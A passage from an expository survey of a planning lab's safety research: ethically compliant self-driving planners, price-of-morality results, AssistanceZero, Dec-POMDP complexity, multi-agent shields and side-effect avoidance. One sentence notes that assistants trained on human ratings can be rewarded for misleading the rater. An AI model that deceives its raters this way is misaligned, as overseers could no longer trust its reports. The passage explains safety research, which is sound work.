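To solve this problem, the planner uses the expected number of times the machine takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The principle becomes a constraint on those numbers. For the three theories in the paper, the constraint is linear, so standard software can find the best policy.

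The example is a car crossing a city. It can drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it, and one road in five has heavy pedestrian traffic. Without a moral constraint, it takes the shortest route and speeds all the way.

Under divine command theory, an act is wrong if God forbids it. In the model, the designers list forbidden states, and a policy is immoral if any of its actions has any chance of leading to one. The list includes speeding, and driving at the speed limit among many pedestrians. The car still takes the shortest route but slows down when many pedestrians are around.

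W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties holds that people have several basic duties, which can conflict. The car has a duty to drive carefully and a lesser duty not to crawl along an empty road. Each breach carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance. When the tolerance is high, the car sometimes speeds on the first road and drives normally after that.

In virtue ethics, the right action is what a virtuous person would do. The designers supply examples of good driving, and the car may take only actions that one of the examples shows for the same state. If the drivers in the examples avoid highways, the school and the college, so does the car, even when this takes it far out of its way.

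Svegliato and colleagues call the cost of compliance the price of morality. It is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best unconstrained policy and the value of the best moral one:

ψ = maxₛ | V_moral(s) − V_unconstrained(s) |

The table gives this price on three routes, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

| Theory and setting | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
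|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command, no speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command, also slow near crowds | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, strictest tolerance | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, loosest tolerance | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue, cautious examples | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue, also avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Unlike the loss that Saisubramanian's slack allows, the price of morality has no upper limit, and on one route it nearly equaled the cost of the unconstrained trip. Two of the theories produced identical results on every route because the cautious examples lead to the same driving as the longer list of forbidden states. The results therefore depended on the information the designers put into the ethical context, not on which of the two theories they chose.

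In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics each programmed the car twice, once with the duties framework and once by editing the reward function. They had to ensure that the car never sped among heavy pedestrian traffic and that it committed a lesser violation at most once on average. With the framework, all seven produced the fastest policy that met these requirements. When they edited the reward function, most produced cars that were too reckless or too slow. They took an average of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes without it. However, the framework directly expresses a limit on the average number of violations, which a reward function expresses poorly. The study shows that the framework suits that kind of rule, but seven people and one rule are too few to show that it makes moral programming easier in general.

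### Who supplies the morality

An ethically compliant system takes its moral theory and moral facts as given. If a self-driving car's ethical context covers pedestrians but not wildlife, the car can comply fully and still run over a deer. Svegliato and colleagues accept this limitation and propose that manufacturers tell owners which moral requirements a system follows and what those requirements leave out, and that developers keep consulting the people affected. When those people disagree, the researchers suggest requiring the system to satisfy several principles at once, which may leave it with no acceptable policy.

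In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein examined in more detail whose interests the system considers. A moral community is everyone whose welfare counts in a decision. The three earlier theories leave this community implicit, so designers can overlook cyclists, for example. The later paper lets designers list the members and model what each one stands to gain or lose.

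The test case was a merge of two lanes where a self-driving car had the right of way. The car could go ahead or let another car in, and every car lost a point for each moment it waited. An act-utilitarian principle required the self-driving car to choose actions whose total benefit to the other drivers came within a set tolerance of the maximum. With a tolerance below 1.8, it always let the other car in. Between 1.8 and 3.8, its choice depended on the situation, and above 3.8 it always went first. Under a version of the Golden Rule, which limited the loss to each driver separately, the car could always go first at any tolerance of 0.48 or more.

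Nashed and colleagues say that no ethical theory is best for every problem and that designers should compare what each one permits. They also see an advantage in a principle that sometimes permits no policy. When they added a risk of accidents to the merging problem, the Golden Rule rejected every policy at tolerances below 0.5. That result should make designers ask whether the machine belongs on the road at all. The utilitarian principle, by contrast, always returns a policy, even if every option is bad.

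Another of their experiments makes the problem of moral facts harder to dismiss. They replaced the car's model of how its actions affect other drivers with an uninformative one. The utilitarian and Golden Rule cars then went first at every tolerance. Both still complied with their principles but lacked the information to identify the drivers they were holding up. Nashed and colleagues conclude that engineers need to meet the people affected and get help from social scientists, and that crowdsourced opinions are too general. This is sensible advice, but it means people do most of the moral work before the planner runs.

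Researchers outside the group have since worked on how machines can make decisions when it is uncertain which moral theory is right. One approach uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The machine evaluates each possible outcome as if in hindsight, checking whether the choice would be regrettable because another action could have led to something morally better. Each theory can raise different objections, and the machine picks the action with the fewest unanswered objections. Work in 2025 extended this from single choices to plans. The approach deals with the same kind of decision as Svegliato's system but doesn't require choosing a single theory beforehand, though someone must still describe the outcomes and how each theory judges them.

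### After Amherst

By 2020, Wray was working at the Alliance Innovation Lab in Santa Clara, which belongs to the Nissan, Renault and Mitsubishi alliance. He and his colleague Stefan Witwicki co-wrote the main competence papers, which the lab partly funded. The work reached a prototype car, but the published results on learning competence all come from simulation. Pineda moved into machine-learning research and led the development of MBRL-Lib (2021), a software library for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. Like his Amherst work, it involves planning, but it is a general research tool and does not address the handover problem.

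Svegliato joined Russell's center at Berkeley and kept working with Nashed for a time. In *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (2023), Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett observed that different research communities had developed their own ideas of the harm that automated decisions cause and how to remedy it. At Berkeley, Svegliato also worked on testing how well language models resist misuse.

His main later work on alignment is AssistanceZero (2025), which he developed with Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell, Anca Dragan and others. It trains an AI assistant through an assistance game, in which a person and the assistant share a goal that only the person knows, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Many assistants learn from human ratings, which can reward them for misleading the rater. The shared goal is meant to remove that incentive.

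The team tested the method in the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helped a player build something without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the player had. AssistanceZero builds on AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts the player's actions and the rewards, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible moves. AssistanceZero outperformed assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without such a search. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

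AssistanceZero starts from different premises than ethical compliance. The Amherst car is given its destination and its moral rules before it sets off, and the rules can forbid the fastest route. The Minecraft assistant has to infer the person's goal, and no separate principle limits how it may help. If that goal were harmful, the assistance game itself would give the assistant no reason to refuse. AssistanceZero has more in common with the competence-aware system, which also learns to predict a person's behavior and uses those predictions to plan. However, assistance games come from Russell's group, so Svegliato's work on them belongs more to Berkeley's research program than to Zilberstein's.

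## Safety in the work of the earlier students: Bernstein, Amato, Petrik and Kumar

Bernstein, Amato, Petrik and Kumar all graduated before the lab turned to safety. They studied planning for teams and ways to find good approximate plans when exact ones are too hard to compute. Amato, Petrik and Kumar later published on safety, but only Kumar did so with Zilberstein's group.

### Why it is hard to guarantee what a team will do

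Bernstein's main result concerns Dec-POMDPs, in which several agents share a reward but each sees only part of the situation. An agent's policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. Suppose two delivery robots each have three possible actions and make one of two observations after each action. Over five steps, one robot can face 31 observation sequences, so it has 3³¹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, possible policies. The two robots have about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs of policies, and a sixth step raises that to about 10⁶⁰.

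Some algorithms avoid comparing every pair, but they cannot be efficient in every case. In their 2000 conference paper *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that finding the best policies for two or more agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, even if P equals NP, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent, exact algorithms need at most exponential time, even if the agent sees only part of the situation.

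The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a given set of tiles can cover a huge grid so that all neighboring tiles match. Each agent sees one position on the grid and must name a tile for it without knowing which position the other agent saw. They lose a point if their answers could not belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of never losing a point only if a valid tiling exists and both follow it, so finding perfect policies means solving the puzzle.

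For Dec-MDPs, the conference paper proved the same result for three or more agents, and the journal version extended it to two agents. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

The lost point in the proof could equally represent a collision, so deciding whether two robots with separate views have any policies that never lead to a collision is also NEXP-complete. Checking existing policies is easier, especially if they are compact. Engineers can guarantee the behavior of a particular team, but they have no efficient general method for finding a safe team policy or proving that none exists. These are worst-case results, and many practical problems are easier.

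Limiting each agent's memory is one way to make the problem manageable. In *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Bernstein, Amato and colleagues represented each agent's policy as a finite-state controller, a machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node determines the agent's action, and the observation that follows determines the next node. Their algorithm adds nodes, then removes or improves them without making the policy worse. Given enough time, it gets as close to the best value as the user wants. In practice it usually runs out of time or memory first, so they also offered a faster version without that guarantee.

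Bernstein's last confirmed paper, written with Amato and Zilberstein, appeared in 2010 and was also about finite-state controllers. No primary source confirms a later job, and nothing connects him with the lab's safety research.

### Blocking unsafe joint actions

Amato, an associate professor at Northeastern University, works on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. This is dangerous when an error can cause a crash. One remedy is a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

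*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Elsayed-Aly, Bharadwaj, Amato and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to teams, but its method required agents to communicate before every move. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gave each agent its own shield. Its algorithm starts from a central shield, which lists the safe combinations of actions, and divides it into separate permissions for each agent, so that any combination of permitted actions is safe.

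Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. The only unsafe combination is for both to go. The algorithm starts with a safe combination, such as both waiting, and then checks whether the first robot can also be allowed to go. This adds only the combination in which the first robot goes and the second waits, which is safe, so the algorithm allows it. Allowing the second robot to go as well would make a collision possible, so the algorithm rules this out. The first robot now has the right of way, and the two don't need to communicate.

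The drawback is that the second robot is not allowed to go even when the first one waits, although going would then be safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by letting agents learn to choose among sets of rules that have been certified as safe in advance.

In the 2022 tests, separate shields were only slightly more restrictive than a central shield. Two robots with five actions each had to swap places in a simulated grid. Of the 25 possible combinations of actions, the central shield allowed 23.30 on average and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The shielded robots never collided. In a harder test, the agents had momentum but could not observe their speed. Starting from random positions, unshielded agents committed about 116 safety violations per 100 test runs, while shielded agents committed none and earned more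 reward.

This guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got them right. Their shield for two robots on a grid had 71,130 states before they simplified it. A central shield tends to grow exponentially with the number of agents.

The 2022 method also required all agents to have the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) dropped this requirement. An agent that can't tell two situations apart needs an action that is safe in both. The paper's algorithm lists the possible ways to divide permissions in each situation. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for a consistent set of yes-or-no choices, to pick one division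 per situation so that every agent always has a permitted action. The general problem is undecidable, so the algorithm sometimes fails even when a shield exists.

They tested the shields on two agents that could see only adjacent squares unless they turned on a flashlight, which then had to recharge. On a small grid with a recharge time of three steps, agents whose shields had a one-step memory scored 74.9. Unshielded agents scored 83.4 but committed about seven violations per 100 runs. When the recharge time was six steps, the shielded agents' score fell to 30.0, while the unshielded agents' score hardly changed. On a larger grid, the shielded agents scored higher on average than the unshielded ones, whose results varied widely. Guaranteeing safety can therefore greatly reduce performance when agents rarely know where the others are, but it doesn't always do so.

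Both methods need a list of forbidden outcomes. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis had agents learn from experience which actions were unsafe. Each agent scores its own actions and rejects those below a threshold. Training lowers the scores until every combination of actions known to be unsafe contains at least one rejected action. An agent may always take its highest-scoring action, so it always has at least one available. In a navigation task and the cooking game Overcooked, violations fell to zero. However, the agents had to commit violations to learn, and the method works only if all agents see the full state and a safe action always exists.

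Learned shields resemble Saisubramanian's work on side effects, because in both cases the agents discover what counts as harm after they start acting. But Amato and his colleagues took their idea of safety from formal methods. The 2024 paper cites one by Zilberstein and Claudia Goldman for the Dec-POMDP, a model of teamwork that came from Amherst, while the 2022 and 2025 papers do not cite Zilberstein. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, a presentation of their National Science Foundation project, Tripakis and Amato (2024) named autonomous cars and teams of language models as possible applications.

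### Planning with the wrong probabilities

Petrik, at the University of New Hampshire, studies what a planner should do when its transition probabilities may be wrong. A robust MDP replaces each set of probabilities with a range of plausible ones, usually estimated from data, and plans for the worst of them:

V(s) = minₐ max_P [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose the delivery robot has only a range for how often the door in the short corridor is shut, from 10% to 50% of the time. The short corridor then takes between 2.8 and 6 minutes on average, and the long one takes 5. A robust planner compares the worst-case average of 6 minutes with 5 and chooses the long corridor.

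Planning for the worst case can be too cautious when a company already has a working policy and wants to know whether a new one is better. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Petrik, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow proposed comparing the two policies under the same probabilities:

maximize over π: min_P [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ]

Here ρ is a policy's expected return and π_B is the existing policy, called the baseline. Keeping the baseline gives a difference of zero, so the best policy can't score below zero. If the true probabilities are within the assumed range, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

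For example, suppose a crowded lobby adds between 0 and 4 minutes to every delivery, and the robot now uses the long corridor, where trips take between 5 and 9 minutes. With the door shut one time in five, the short corridor would take between 3.6 and 7.6 minutes on average. The crowd delays both routes equally, so switching to the short corridor would save an average of 1.4 minutes however crowded the lobby is. A robot that compared the short corridor's worst case of 7.6 minutes with the long corridor's best case of 5 minutes would find no reason to switch.

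The method can also improve the policy where the data are good and keep the baseline where the data are poor. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard. Their approximate algorithm still outperformed standard methods on several test problems.

Petrik's more recent work also deals with bad luck, which is possible even when the probabilities are right. In *Risk-Averse Total-Reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2025), Xihong Su, Julien Grand-Clément and Petrik studied measures of risk that give extra weight to bad outcomes. They proved that, for tasks certain to end eventually, the best policy needs to consider only the current state, which makes it easier to analyze and use.

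Petrik's baseline guarantee and Saisubramanian's slack both limit losses on the main task. But slack allows a loss to prevent a separate harm, while Petrik's method allows no loss and has no separate measure of harm. A robust delivery robot would still scatter the papers, because better estimates of the door contain no information about whether anyone minds. The 2016 paper came four years before the lab's main side-effect papers. It builds on robust optimization, which operations researchers had already applied to MDPs by 2005. Petrik's link to the safety agenda is his training at Amherst and the mathematics that his work and the agenda share.

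### Harm that builds up during a trip

Kumar, at Singapore Management University, worked on side effects directly. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues including Kumar and Zilberstein, studies harm that depends on a sequence of actions. People may tolerate a car that occasionally drives fast through a puddle, but not one that does so for much of the trip. Saisubramanian's earlier method assigns a separate penalty to each action in each state, so it can't represent this difference. Adding a count of puddles to the state would help, but designers often don't know in advance what to count, and a larger state can make planning too slow.

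The team's method begins with complete trips that a person has labeled as causing no harm, mild harm or severe harm. From these it learns a finite-state controller. Bernstein and Amato used such controllers to represent policies, but here the controller only tracks what has happened. The designers supply a list of features, such as puddles, nearby pedestrians and high speed. After each action, the controller moves to a new node depending on which features are present, and at the end of the trip it gives a probability for each level of harm.

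The training algorithm, expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through and adjusting the controller's probabilities to fit the labels. Kumar and Zilberstein had used the same algorithm to plan for Dec-POMDPs in 2010.

The robot then plans with the controller's node as part of its state. It looks for the policy with the best task value that satisfies two kinds of limit:

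V* − V(π) ≤ ζ

y(c) ≤ α_c for each level of harm c

V* is the best possible task value, ζ is the slack, y(c) is the expected frequency of harm c, and α_c is the highest frequency the user will accept. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained MDP, and standard software can solve it.

Srivastava and colleagues adapted the box-pushing and driving worlds from the earlier side-effect experiments. Dirtying more than a quarter of a rug counted as severe harm by the box-pushing robot. The car caused mild harm by driving fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route, and severe harm by doing so near pedestrians. With eight nodes, the controller correctly classified 91.4% of new box-pushing trips after training on 75. With seven nodes, it correctly classified 89.3% of new driving trips after training on 300.

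Robots that planned only for their task caused harm on about 97% of box-pushing trips and on every driving trip. With the new method, neither robot caused any harm in 10,000 simulated trips once the slack reached 15% for driving and 20% for box-pushing. Saisubramanian's earlier method barely reduced the harm, but it was not designed for the kind of harm being tested.

In a simpler test, where each action's harm was separate, the earlier method failed because it allowed a loss of only 0.05 units per action. Wrapping the box would have protected the rug at a loss of 5 units, exactly the slack available, but the robot never did it, even with a perfect model of the harm. The new planner could use all the slack at once.

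As with the earlier method, a robot can't learn the cause of a harm that its features don't describe. In these tests the robots also collected their examples by exploring, so they had to cause harm before they could learn to avoid it. The limit on harm discounts later events, and the controller reports harm only when the trip ends, so harm can occur more often than the limit is meant to allow. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 10% limit would allow harm on about 13% of trips that last 30 steps. A limit of zero, which the team used in its main tests, avoids this problem.

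The paper is the clearest case of an earlier student joining the safety agenda, though Kumar worked with two of the people who created it. His work on safe learning without them takes a different approach. In *FlowPG* (2023), Janaka Brahmanage, Jiajing Ling and Kumar considered agents whose every action must satisfy constraints, such as a limit on a robot's power. The designers state these constraints in advance, so the agent doesn't have to learn what people object to. The researchers trained a neural network to convert the agent's choices into permitted actions, which cut violations by up to a factor of ten in some tests.
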